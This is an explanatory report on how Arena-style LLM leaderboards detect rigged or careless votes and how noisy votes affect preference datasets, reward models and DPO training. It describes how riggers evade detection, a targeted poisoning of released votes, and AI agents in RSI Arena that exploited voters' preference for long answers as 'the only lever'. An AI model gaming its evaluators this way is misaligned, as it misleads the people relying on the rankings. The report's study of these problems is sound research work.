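In the platform's founding paper, Chiang and colleagues described a test that compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. Suppose 99 people have compared A with B, and 80 chose A and 19 chose B. The software codes a vote for B as 1 and a vote for A as 0, then calculates how often past votes were at least as high as the new one:

p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high) / (1 + number of past votes)

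A new vote for B gets p = 20/100, or 0.2. A vote for A gets p = 1, because every past vote was at least 0. The software then adds up the evidence over a visitor's first *j* votes with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_j)

A vote with p = 0.2 adds 3.2 to *M*, and a vote with p = 1 adds nothing. The software checks each visitor at five random points in their first 100 votes, so that a rigger can't prepare for the checks. It flags the visitor if *M* is above a threshold that an honest voter would exceed by chance 2% of the time. The threshold is 35.0 after ten votes and 60.4 after twenty. Someone who voted for B every time would score 32.2 after ten votes and not be flagged, but would be flagged after twenty with a score of 64.4.

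The test is much less likely to flag a visitor who votes by flipping a coin. On this pair, half of their votes would add 3.2 to the total and the other half nothing, an average of 1.6 per vote. The threshold rises by more than 2 per vote, so they would almost never reach it. As printed, the test is better at finding people who keep voting in the same unusual way than people who vote without reading the responses.

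Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 visitors. They had picked 25 by hand because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent a hundred times, and drew the other 25 at random from people with at least 50 votes and normal prompts. At the stricter of two settings, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous visitors | 13 | 12 |
| Normal visitors | 1 | 24 |

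The paper describes this as a true positive rate of 90%, which is roughly the share of flagged visitors who were anomalous (13 out of 14). The term usually means the share of anomalous visitors that the test catches, which was 13 out of 25, or 52%. The anomalous visitors it missed had behaved abnormally only some of the time.

The high share of correct flags also depends on half the sample being anomalous. If only 50 of 1,000 people who vote regularly were anomalous, the method would, at the same rates, flag 26 of them along with 38 honest people. The 4% false-alarm rate comes from one false alarm among 25 normal visitors, so the real rate could be well above or below that.

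Other platforms have adopted the method. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a site for comparing answers about scientific literature, uses the same formula and the same five random checks.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a different test. It starts from how ordinary visitors vote, and multiplies together the probabilities that such a visitor would have cast each of the votes in question. The smaller the product *L*, the stranger the record:

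T = −2 × ln L

To test a voter, the software simulates many honest voters and calculates what share have a *T* at least as high as that voter's. This share is the p-value, and the platform flags the voter if it is below 0.01.

Suppose a platform flags voters with unusual records, using a threshold that about one in a hundred honest voters will fail by chance. A visitor has judged ten battles, each with a favourite that ordinary voters choose 80% of the time. About 3.3% of honest voters would pick five or more underdogs, so a visitor with five passes. Only 0.6% would pick six or more, so the platform flags a visitor with six. A coin flipper picks six or more underdogs 38% of the time, so this test can catch careless voters when one model is much stronger than the other. If the favourites win only 55% of the time, it takes about 540 votes to have an even chance of catching a coin flipper.

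In simulations, the test exposed riggers who chose at random whenever the target model was absent. A rigger who mostly votes as ordinary visitors do is much harder to catch. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the published scores. Anyone who imitates the public ranking would then copy its errors, which the platform could recognise because it knows the true scores. More noise made riggers easier to detect but also ranked more models incorrectly. Neighbouring models at the top of Arena's table are about a point apart, so even a little noise would change their order.

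### Suspending voters and discarding improbable votes

Min and colleagues tested simpler rules on their own simulated attacks. One rule discards a visitor's next 200 votes after the visitor does the same thing in 100 battles in a row. It removed 80% of the places gained by a rigger who voted for the target model and skipped every battle without it. A person who only comes to chat might also skip 100 votes in a row, but would lose little because they don't vote. The rule works because this attack is so repetitive, and it doesn't protect against an attack with more varied votes.

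Another rule filters out votes for unlikely results, regardless of who cast them. If the scores give model A more than a 70% chance of beating B and B wins, the software drops the vote. Riggers who exploited every battle still raised their target by six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. With a 90% cut-off, the filter made almost no difference.

The 70% rule would also seriously distort the results. If A leads B by 200 points, honest voters prefer B's answer in 24% of battles. The rule would delete all of those votes, so A would appear to win every time. The rule also wouldn't help between closely rated models, where rigging matters most. A 70% chance of winning requires a lead of 147 points, nearly three times the gap between Arena's first and fiftieth models in May 2026, so the rule would not have removed any votes between models in the top fifty.

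### Weighting voters by reliability

A platform can also keep doubtful votes and count them for less. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed a way to do this for online workers who rank items such as documents or images. Their model, known as Crowd-BT, adds one number per voter to the Bradley-Terry model. Voter *k* reports their true preference with probability *h* and the opposite with probability 1 − *h*. If *p* is the usual Bradley-Terry chance that A beats B, then:

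P(voter k picks A) = h × p + (1 − h) × (1 − p)

In a pair where A has a 64% chance of winning, a voter with *h* = 1 picks A 64% of the time. With *h* = 0.9 that drops to 61%, the same as if the voter flipped a coin in one of every five battles. With *h* = 0.5 it is 50%, as it would be for any pair of models, and with *h* = 0 it is 36%.

*Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) notes that a fully reliable voter can still choose the weaker model. Here, such a voter (*h* = 1) does so 36% of the time, because tastes and answers vary.

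The scores and reliabilities are both unknown at the start, so the software alternates between fitting the scores with the reliabilities held fixed and fitting the reliabilities with the scores held fixed. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes this procedure. According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), a voter whose *h* settles near 0.5 has no influence on the scores. If *h* falls below 0.5, the software counts that person's vote for B as evidence for A.

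Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, define reliability differently, as sensitivity to differences in quality. Each judge has a multiplier γ (gamma) that stretches or shrinks the gap between two models' scores:

effective gap = γ × (a − b)

A judge with γ = 1 votes as the ordinary formula predicts, and a judge with γ near 0 votes at random. The table compares a Crowd-BT voter with *h* = 0.75 to a judge with γ = 0.5. The two behave alike when models are 100 points apart.

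| Gap in points | Fully reliable voter picks the stronger model | Crowd-BT, h = 0.75 | Sensitivity, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 57% | 57% |
| 200 | 76% | 63% | 64% |
| 400 | 91% | 70% | 76% |
| 800 | 99% | 75% | 91% |

The Crowd-BT voter picks the better answer at most 75% of the time, however obvious the difference, which fits someone who often votes without looking. The less sensitive judge misses small differences but notices large ones, which fits someone who reads both answers but lacks the knowledge to see a subtle error. Arena has both kinds of voter, and neither formula describes both well.

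Xu and colleagues built their method for language models that act as judges. In their simulations, treating all judges as equal produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around biased estimates. With a multiplier for each judge, the intervals covered the true scores about 95% of the time. The simulations used 5 to 20 judges, each with a very large number of votes.

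*am-ELO* applies the same formula to people and allows the multiplier, called ability, to be negative. A voter with negative ability tends to prefer the models that everyone else ranks lower, and the method treats that voter as anomalous. Reversing the sign of every score and every ability would fit the votes equally well, so the method relies on the assumption that most voters are responsible to determine which end of the ranking is the top.

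The paper reports that, in simulations with disturbed votes, its method cut the inconsistency of scores to 30% of traditional Elo's. Part of this gain would not carry over to Arena, because traditional Elo scores depend on the order in which votes arrive, and Arena already avoids that by fitting all its votes together.

### Too few votes per voter

Reliability estimates need a long record, but the voters in Arena's public log cast fewer than four votes each on average.

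Suppose a visitor votes in four battles, and in each one a reliable voter would have an 80% chance of picking the favourite. A reliable voter will pick the favourite in two or fewer of the four 18% of the time, while someone voting at random will pick it in three or more 31% of the time. After four votes, the software would therefore sometimes rate the random voter above the reliable one.

Unreliable voters are much harder to detect when the models being compared are close in quality. Telling a reliable voter from one who votes at random takes as many votes as telling the two models apart, since both require testing whether a win rate differs from 50%. For models 10 rating points apart, it takes about 4,600 decisive votes from the same person to have an even chance of telling that they aren't voting at random.

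Researchers have ways to keep such estimates from becoming absurd. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) adds an imaginary voter to stabilize the Crowd-BT fit. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses a Bayesian version, in which an estimate starts from a prior assumption and moves away from it as evidence comes in. But these methods can't supply missing information. The estimate for a voter with three votes stays close to the starting assumption, so the platform still treats nearly everyone alike.

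*am-ELO* proposes excluding voters until they have cast enough votes. This would stop new riggers and careless visitors from influencing the leaderboard, but it would also exclude people who try the site once with a real question, such as a teacher. On Arena, the rule could exclude most voters, and the leaderboard would then reflect the tastes of the site's most frequent users.

More traffic doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Xu and colleagues prove their guarantees for a fixed group of judges who each keep casting more votes, but a public website grows largely by attracting new people, who start with no voting history.

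### Dissent that looks like carelessness

Even a long record of votes would not include the reasons for them. Arena would log the same vote for the weaker of two models from a visitor who clicked without reading, one who prefers short answers and thought the weaker model's was better, and one who saw no difference between the answers and picked one anyway.

Zhao and colleagues found that careful students hardly agreed on open-ended questions, and they consider this a main obstacle to removing careless votes. They think a platform might do better by comparing voters' whole rankings of the models, because people who disagree about single answers often agree on which models are better overall. This wouldn't work for a visitor who casts only four votes, which are too few to form a ranking.

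Careful voters can often disagree, as a further check in the founding paper shows. The Berkeley experts who rejudged the battles against Llama-2-13B also rejudged battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two experts agreed with each other on 79% of these. The original visitors agreed with the first expert on 74% and with the second on 83%, so they matched the second expert more often than the first expert did.

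Removing voters who disagree with the majority changes the result even when nobody cheats. Suppose 80% of voters prefer A to B in 60% of battles, while the other 20% prefer A in only 30%. Together they give A 54% of the votes and a lead of 28 rating points. If a filter removes the minority as unreliable, A's share rises to 60% and its lead to 70 points. If Crowd-BT treats the majority's preferences as correct and gives the minority an *h* of 0, it reverses the minority's votes, and A's lead grows to 85 points.

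That is an extreme case. Crowd-BT gives each voter a single number, *h*, for all pairs, so a person who agrees with the majority about most models but disagrees about a few keeps a high *h*. Groups with consistently different needs, such as people who always write in Polish, are at greater risk of getting a low *h*.

Reliability scores based on agreement can penalize the most careful voters. If most voters chose the answer with the wrong cake pan because it looked thorough, the one who worked out the areas would be the outlier. The model would give that person's votes less weight and strengthen whatever bias the others share. Xu and colleagues warn that their multiplier measures how well a judge fits the ranking the method has learned, not whether the judge is correct. *am-ELO* suggests that a platform reward voters in proportion to their ability, which has the same weakness because it would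 reward people for guessing what everyone else prefers.

### Asking more of each voter

Identical votes can have different causes, so a platform needs evidence beyond the vote itself. It can ask voters for this evidence or collect it in the background. Zhao and colleagues list options such as written reasons, ratings of separate qualities, reputation scores and records of how people behave on the page.

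Asking voters to write a reason could distinguish the three visitors above. The one who likes short answers would say so, the undecided one would struggle to name a difference, and the one who hadn't read the answers might give up and leave. But writing a reason takes time, and Arena doesn't reward visitors for doing it.

Measures that remove coin-flip votes can also drive away careful voters. If a share *r* of votes are coin flips, *n* votes carry as much information as n(1 − r)² careful ones. Removing every coin flip leaves n(1 − r) careful votes, so precision improves only if fewer than a share *r* of the careful voters leave too. When 5% of votes are coin flips, requiring voters to give reasons reduces precision if it drives away more than 5% of careful voters. When 20% are coin flips, the platform can lose up to 20% of careful voters before precision falls.

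This calculation covers only random votes. If the bad votes all lean the same way, a smaller, cleaner set may be better even if it is much less precise, as long as filtering doesn't leave a narrower group of voters. The people most willing to write a paragraph about two chatbots' answers, for example, probably have different tastes from other voters.

Attention checks require less effort from visitors. RSI Arena mixed in battles where one answer was off-topic, and nearly everyone passed. On Arena, such checks would seldom reach careless voters. If one battle in twenty were a check, a visitor with four battles would have a 19% chance of seeing one, and someone voting at random would pass it half the time. More frequent checks would catch more people, but they would also show more off-topic answers to visitors who came for real help.

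Reading time, which RSI Arena also used, is easier to collect and doesn't interrupt voters. It distinguishes a vote cast after two seconds from one cast after two minutes, even if both are for the same response.

Paid panels give the most control, because a company can choose the participants, test them and dismiss those who fail. The main obstacle is the amount of work. A 90% chance of separating two models 10 points apart requires 12,700 decisive votes. At four minutes per battle, about the pace of the experts in Arena's founding paper, those votes would take about 850 hours for one pair. Careful readers may need fewer votes if they see the difference more clearly than visitors do, but Arena ranks hundreds of models.

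Panels also lose some of the realism that makes Arena attractive. A visitor who needs a letter to a landlord knows what the letter has to achieve, while a paid participant invents a request or judges somebody else's. According to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, using known annotators allows control over skills, backgrounds and incentives, but their judgments may not carry over to ordinary use. They cite earlier research in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated generated text very differently than schoolteachers did.

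A platform could keep the open vote and also pay a small panel to rejudge a random sample each month, as the Berkeley students did once with 160 battles. The sample would be far too small to rank models with similar scores, but it could show whether the crowd's error was growing and which models benefited from it.

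## What bad votes do to preference datasets

Arena's votes also end up in preference datasets, collections of prompts, answer pairs and votes that developers use to train and test models. Some developers use these datasets to train a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. Others tune a chatbot directly on the winning answers, or use the votes to check whether a language model can stand in for human judges. A bad vote can mislead a model trained on it, even if it barely affects the leaderboard.

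### The released votes

The first large set came out in July 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) presented it as a free alternative to companies' private data, citing an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. LMSYS (2024) released the next set for a contest, with $100,000 in prizes, to predict which answer a visitor would choose. Arena (2025) later added 140,000 votes from its redesigned and older sites. The table also includes two collections that *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes.

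| Release | Votes | Voting period | Prompts and answers included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33K conversations | 33,000 | April–June 2023 | Yes |
| 55K contest set | 55,000 | – | Yes |
| 100K preference set | 106,000 | June–August 2024 | Yes |
| 140K preference set | 140,000 | April–July 2025 | Yes |
| Log for ranking tutorials | 1.8 million | April 2023–August 2024 | No |

The log is by far the largest, but nobody can train a chatbot on it because it has no text. The other four hold about 334,000 votes if none overlap, less than half a percent of the 82 million that Arena had collected by June 2026. Developers with models on the site can get additional data under Arena's data-sharing policy. Cohere, for example, received 43,729 battles involving its own models, with the full conversations.

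Each record in the 2023 set contains the two models' names, the conversations, the vote, the time, the language and an anonymous voter ID. The set has over 13,000 voters, who cast an average of about 2.5 votes each. The main fields that Arena lists for the 2025 set identify the session but not the voter, so a developer can't use them to follow one person's votes across visits.

Before releasing the 2023 set, the team tried to remove conversations with personal information. It kept and labelled offensive ones so that researchers could study them. Arena warns against training a chatbot on the set without filtering it. Arena also removes duplicate prompts from its releases. None of the descriptions mentions a check on whether voters read the answers.

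In the 2025 set, one bad vote can affect later records. After voting, a visitor can ask a follow-up question, which goes to two new models. Both receive the winning answer as part of the conversation, so if that answer contains a factual error, they have to build on it. About 30% of the votes come from these later rounds.

People who reuse the data can also change what a vote means. Arena's ranking code counts a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model, but *Arena 140K*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the 2025 dataset, codes it as 0, the same as a loss.

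### One label per prompt

A leaderboard combines thousands of votes into one score for each model, but a reward model has to learn which of two particular answers is better, and most Arena prompts have only one vote. If the visitor who asked about cake pans picked the answer with the wrong size, the dataset records that answer as the better one and has no second vote on the prompt to correct the error.

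Votes on similar prompts can offset a bad vote. If a dataset contains hundreds of questions about baking, a reward model may learn from the other votes that accuracy matters. This is less likely for rare subjects, where a few bad votes can make up most of the evidence.

Training on pairs normally uses only votes that pick a winner. If 10% of those votes are random, about 5% of the labels are reversed, since half of the random votes match the voter's real preference by chance. If about 64% of the votes in the 2025 set pick a winner, as in the older log, the set contains about 90,000 such votes, and about 4,500 of their labels would be reversed.

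RSI Arena's attention and reading-time checks suggest that roughly 4% to 23% of votes are coin flips, which would reverse 2% to 12% of labels. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a much higher range of 20% to 40% noisy pairs in real datasets, but its definition of noise also includes errors from social bias and lack of expertise. Coin flips alone could reverse 20% of labels only if 40% of votes were random.

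### How reversed labels flatten rewards

A reward model usually applies the Bradley-Terry formula to single answers instead of whole models. The difference between two answers' rewards, called the margin, predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. If *p* is the share of careful voters who prefer answer A, the correct margin is ln(p / (1 − p)). When a share η (eta) of labels is reversed, the data look like the votes of a Crowd-BT voter with *h* = 1 − η.

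Suppose 90% of careful voters prefer A. If 5% of the labels are reversed, the recorded share preferring A is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10%, or 86%, and the log-odds margin falls from 2.20 to 1.82.

| Careful voters who prefer A | Correct margin | Margin with 5% reversed | Margin with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 1.35 |

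A reward model that fits these data perfectly still ranks A first, but the largest margins shrink the most, as they do on a leaderboard. The margin for a near-unanimous preference is 11 times the margin for a 60–40 preference when all labels are correct, but less than six times when 20% of them are reversed. A chatbot trained on rewards from the partly reversed labels is therefore penalized less for giving an answer that almost everyone dislikes.

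Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot, without a reward model, to make each winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. Wang and colleagues prove that reversed labels have the same flattening effect in DPO.

Real training also has a limited amount of data, and a chatbot can start to memorise individual labels. In both methods, a pair has the most influence when the model confidently ranks it the opposite way from its label. That helps when the model is wrong. But once the model has learned to prefer accurate answers, many of the pairs where it disagrees with the label are ones the voter got wrong.

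### A loss that allows for noise

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects the loss for reversed labels. With L(chosen) as the ordinary loss for a pair and L(rejected) as the loss if the label were the other way round, the corrected loss is:

corrected loss = [(1 − η) × L(chosen) − η × L(rejected)] / (1 − 2η)

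At η = 5%, this comes to 1.056 × L(chosen) − 0.056 × L(rejected). If 100 people all prefer A to B but five press the wrong button, the 95 correct labels contribute 100.3 times the loss for "A is better" and subtract 5.3 times the loss for "B is better". The five reversed labels add back the 5.3 and subtract 0.3 from the 100.3. This leaves exactly 100 times the loss for "A is better", the same total as if nobody had made a mistake.

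The correction doesn't identify which five labels are wrong. It works only on average, and only if the developer knows η. If half of the labels are reversed, the data contain no information about which answer is better, so the formula divides by zero.

Wang and colleagues object that developers can't measure η precisely in practice. Their own loss uses the margin Δ (delta) that the model currently gives the winning answer, and a setting *a* = η / (1 − η):

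loss = −ln((e^Δ + a) / (e^Δ + 1))

This is the ordinary loss when *a* is 0. With a larger *a*, a pair that the model confidently ranks against its label has almost no influence on training, which keeps the model from fitting voters' mistakes. The researchers treat *a* as a setting to tune and prove that overestimating the noise does no harm.

Their proof assumes that one answer is truly better for everyone. Many votes on Arena concern matters of taste, where careful voters disagree. Suppose 70% of voters sincerely prefer A, 30% sincerely prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. If a developer assumes 20% noise, either correction produces a model that predicts 83% will prefer A, because it treats some of the minority's votes as errors.

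### Measured effects of reversed labels

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that two ordinary training methods, DPO and the related SimPO, deteriorated rapidly as the share of reversed labels grew, while methods designed for noise deteriorated less. In the experiments, the probability that a label was reversed depended on the pair of answers.

Corrected losses can undo much of the damage from wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained with its correction on 10% to 30% reversed labels with a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. The corrected models won between 53.4% and 55.1% of comparisons on 2,000 prompts, as judged by a separate reward model rather than by people. Their win rate rose slightly with the share of reversed labels, but the wrong labels themselves can't have helped. The correction may help for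 other reasons, such as errors already present in the original labels.

Finding the individual wrong labels is harder. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates during training how likely each label is to be reversed. When 20% of labels were reversed, it gave the reversed ones an average probability of 47% and the others 20%. If it compared a reversed label with one that wasn't, it would give the reversed one the higher probability about 73% of the time. That is accurate enough for reducing the weight of suspicious labels, but a developer who deleted them all would lose many good ones.

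The same paper reports that a separate reward model's preferences differed from 22.9% of the original labels in UltraFeedback, an AI-labeled dataset. Not all of these differences are labeling errors, since reward models make mistakes and some answers are equally good.

### Why training amplifies a shared bias

Random voting errors make a reward model less confident. If voters share a bias, the reward model learns it as a real preference, and a chatbot trained with that model then shows the same bias in its answers.

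Suppose two answers have the same content but one has headings and bullet points, and 60% of voters choose it. A reward model trained on these votes gives formatting a bonus of 0.41. Standard reward-based training then adjusts the chatbot to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour that is scaled by a setting called β (beta). In theory, the best policy multiplies the odds of formatting an answer by e^(0.41/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise about 58-fold. A chatbot that originally formatted half of its answers would then format 98% of them, although 40% of voters preferred plain text.

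Random errors in the labels do little to prevent this. If 5% of the labels are also reversed at random, the chatbot still formats 97% of its answers. Real training usually stops short of the theoretical optimum, but it shifts the chatbot in the same direction.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured which features of an answer predict a win in seven preference datasets. Software learned how the answers in each pair typically differ, and a language model described those differences. The analysis excluded questions with a correct answer, such as maths problems, and adjusted for length. In Arena's data, formatting with headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing a request lowered it by 31.

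These are correlations, so formatted answers may also have had better content. But a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects what voters wanted. Style control doesn't solve this problem, because it corrects the leaderboard's scores, not the votes. Arena supplies length and formatting counts with the 2025 dataset, which developers can use to make their own correction.

Votes against refusals are a different problem. A visitor who asks for something harmful and votes for the model that provides it is voting sincerely, so filters for careless voters should keep the vote. It lowers the cautious model's leaderboard score by a few points, but when used in training, it rewards a chatbot for helping with harmful requests. In HH-RLHF, another of the datasets, annotators preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, so a developer who combines the two datasets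 trains on conflicting labels.

Movva and colleagues reversed this effect by relabelling the harmful examples in Arena's data. A model trained on the relabelled data improved by 37% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and did no worse overall. This worked because the researchers could identify the pattern and decide they didn't want it. The corrected losses would not have detected it, because they treat errors as random.

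### Ten AI agents learn from their voters

The second stage of RSI Arena shows how developers may use votes when nobody tells them what to look for. After the first round of voting, Huang and colleagues gave each of the ten AI agents the battles that its model had played, between 213 and 276 per agent. Each record contained the prompt, both answers and the vote, but not the opponent's name. The agents then had three days and about 500 GPU hours to improve their models.

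The researchers compared each model with NVIDIA Instruct, which was the same in both rounds. The table shows each model's style-adjusted gap to NVIDIA Instruct, in rating points, before and after.

| Agent | Use of the votes | Gap before | Gap after | Median answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitate preferred answers | −207 | −35 | 61 → 508 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitate preferred answers | −160 | −62 | 326 → 322 |
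| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None in training | −92 | −24 | 342 → 460 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitate preferred answers | −156 | −96 | 269 → 375 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Learn from pairs | −113 | −68 | 358 → 382 |
| Grok 4.7 | Learn from pairs | −56 | −46 | 454 → 401 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitate preferred answers | −70 | −61 | 523 → 414 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Imitate its own rewritten answers | +1 | +7 | 519 → 305 |
| Kimi K3 | Learn from pairs | −112 | −125 | 394 → 468 |
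| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Learn from pairs | −69 | −83 | 335 → 322 |

Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA Instruct, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points. Half of the changes were smaller than 15 points, well within the margins of error. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 172 points, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Some of this was a real improvement, because its earlier answers had often been too short to be useful. The Step-trained model gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

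Huang and colleagues accept that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points without training on any votes, so extra training time alone can produce a large gain. The three models that started lowest all gained at least 60 points, and weak models have the most obvious faults to fix.

Benchmark scores barely changed, and the changes had no clear relation to the changes in rating. The rank correlation was −0.19, and with ten models, chance alone could produce anything between about −0.65 and 0.65. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points but only four points of benchmark progress, measured as a percentage of the distance from the untrained model's score to NVIDIA Instruct's. The MiniMax-trained model lost 18 points on that measure, mainly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the tests required. It also became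 much more willing to help with harmful requests, though it can't have learned this from the votes.

Some agents learned to exploit their voters' taste. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its instructions and training answers to produce longer responses. The records showed no attempt to manipulate the voting itself.

The agents' methods also show how training data can repeat one bad label many times. GLM-5.3 included each of 140 voter-preferred answers 40 times in its training data. If 5% of those votes were wrong, seven worse answers appeared a total of 280 times. GPT-6 Astra avoided some of this risk by using the battles to find faults and writing 76 corrected answers itself, but its model learned from the agent's judgment of what the voters wanted.

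### Training on Arena's data to win on Arena

For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers trained three versions of a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples. The versions differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

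| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge stayed about the same. The researchers call this a conservative estimate because some developers have far more access to private data from Arena, and training on it could bring larger gains.

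A large gain on Arena-Hard is at least a reason to suspect some gain on Arena, since the two sets of rankings correlate at 98.6%. Arena objects that the benchmark does not represent its platform. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, because nobody tested the three versions on human voters.

The experiment doesn't show that the votes caused the improvement. A model trained on Arena battles also becomes familiar with what Arena's visitors ask, and some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to train another model on the same prompts with the votes shuffled.

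### Deliberately false votes in training data

Someone who wants to rig a leaderboard has to outweigh all the honest votes on a model, but changing what a chatbot learns about a narrow subject could take far fewer votes. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 decisive votes has 200 on one company's products, and the accurate answer won 150 of them. Another 101 votes for inaccurate answers would give those answers a majority on that subject, though the added votes would make up only 0.1% of the dataset. If they were spread over many models, the leaderboard might hardly change.

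That example shows how the labels would change, but it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on them would behave, because the chatbot would also learn about accuracy from other subjects. The experiments on reversed labels don't show this either, because they spread errors across the whole dataset. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of such an attack on Arena's released votes.

A correction that assumes the same error rate everywhere would offer little protection, since a 0.1% share of false labels would barely change the estimated rate. The damage is also harder to repair than on a leaderboard. Arena can delete a false vote and recompute its scores in minutes, but it can't recall copies of a dataset or undo training that has used them.

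### Automatic judges inherit the voters' taste

Human votes are slow to collect, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. In 2023, the Berkeley team reported that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time on MT-Bench, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Zhao and colleagues list AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench and MixEval among the benchmarks whose developers cite a high correlation with Arena as evidence that the benchmarks work. *VisionArena*, a set of 230,000 conversations about images, comes with a similar 500-prompt benchmark for approximating Arena's rankings.

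Random votes do limited harm when votes are used to check a judge's accuracy. If 10% of decisive votes are coin flips, even a judge that always picked the answer careful voters preferred would agree with only 95% of the votes. A developer might underrate that judge, but would underrate competing judges too. Coin flips affect a comparison of rankings even less, because they leave the order of the models the same on average.

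A bias that voters share can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 60% of voters choose the well-formatted answer with the wrong cake pan. On questions like that, a judge that calculates the areas agrees with 40% of the votes, and one that prefers formatting agrees with 60%. A developer who tunes a judge to match the votes will move it towards preferring formatting. If other developers then use that judge to choose training data, the voters' bias reaches models that never appeared on Arena.

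Results from the first round of RSI Arena show that a high correlation with human ratings can prove little. Across the ten agent-trained models, the rank correlation with the uncorrected human ratings was 0.95 for WildBench's scores and 0.85 for Arena-Hard's. It was 0.78 for the models' median answer length, slightly higher than the 0.77 for GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In the second stage, one agent chose its training prompts and model versions using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did.
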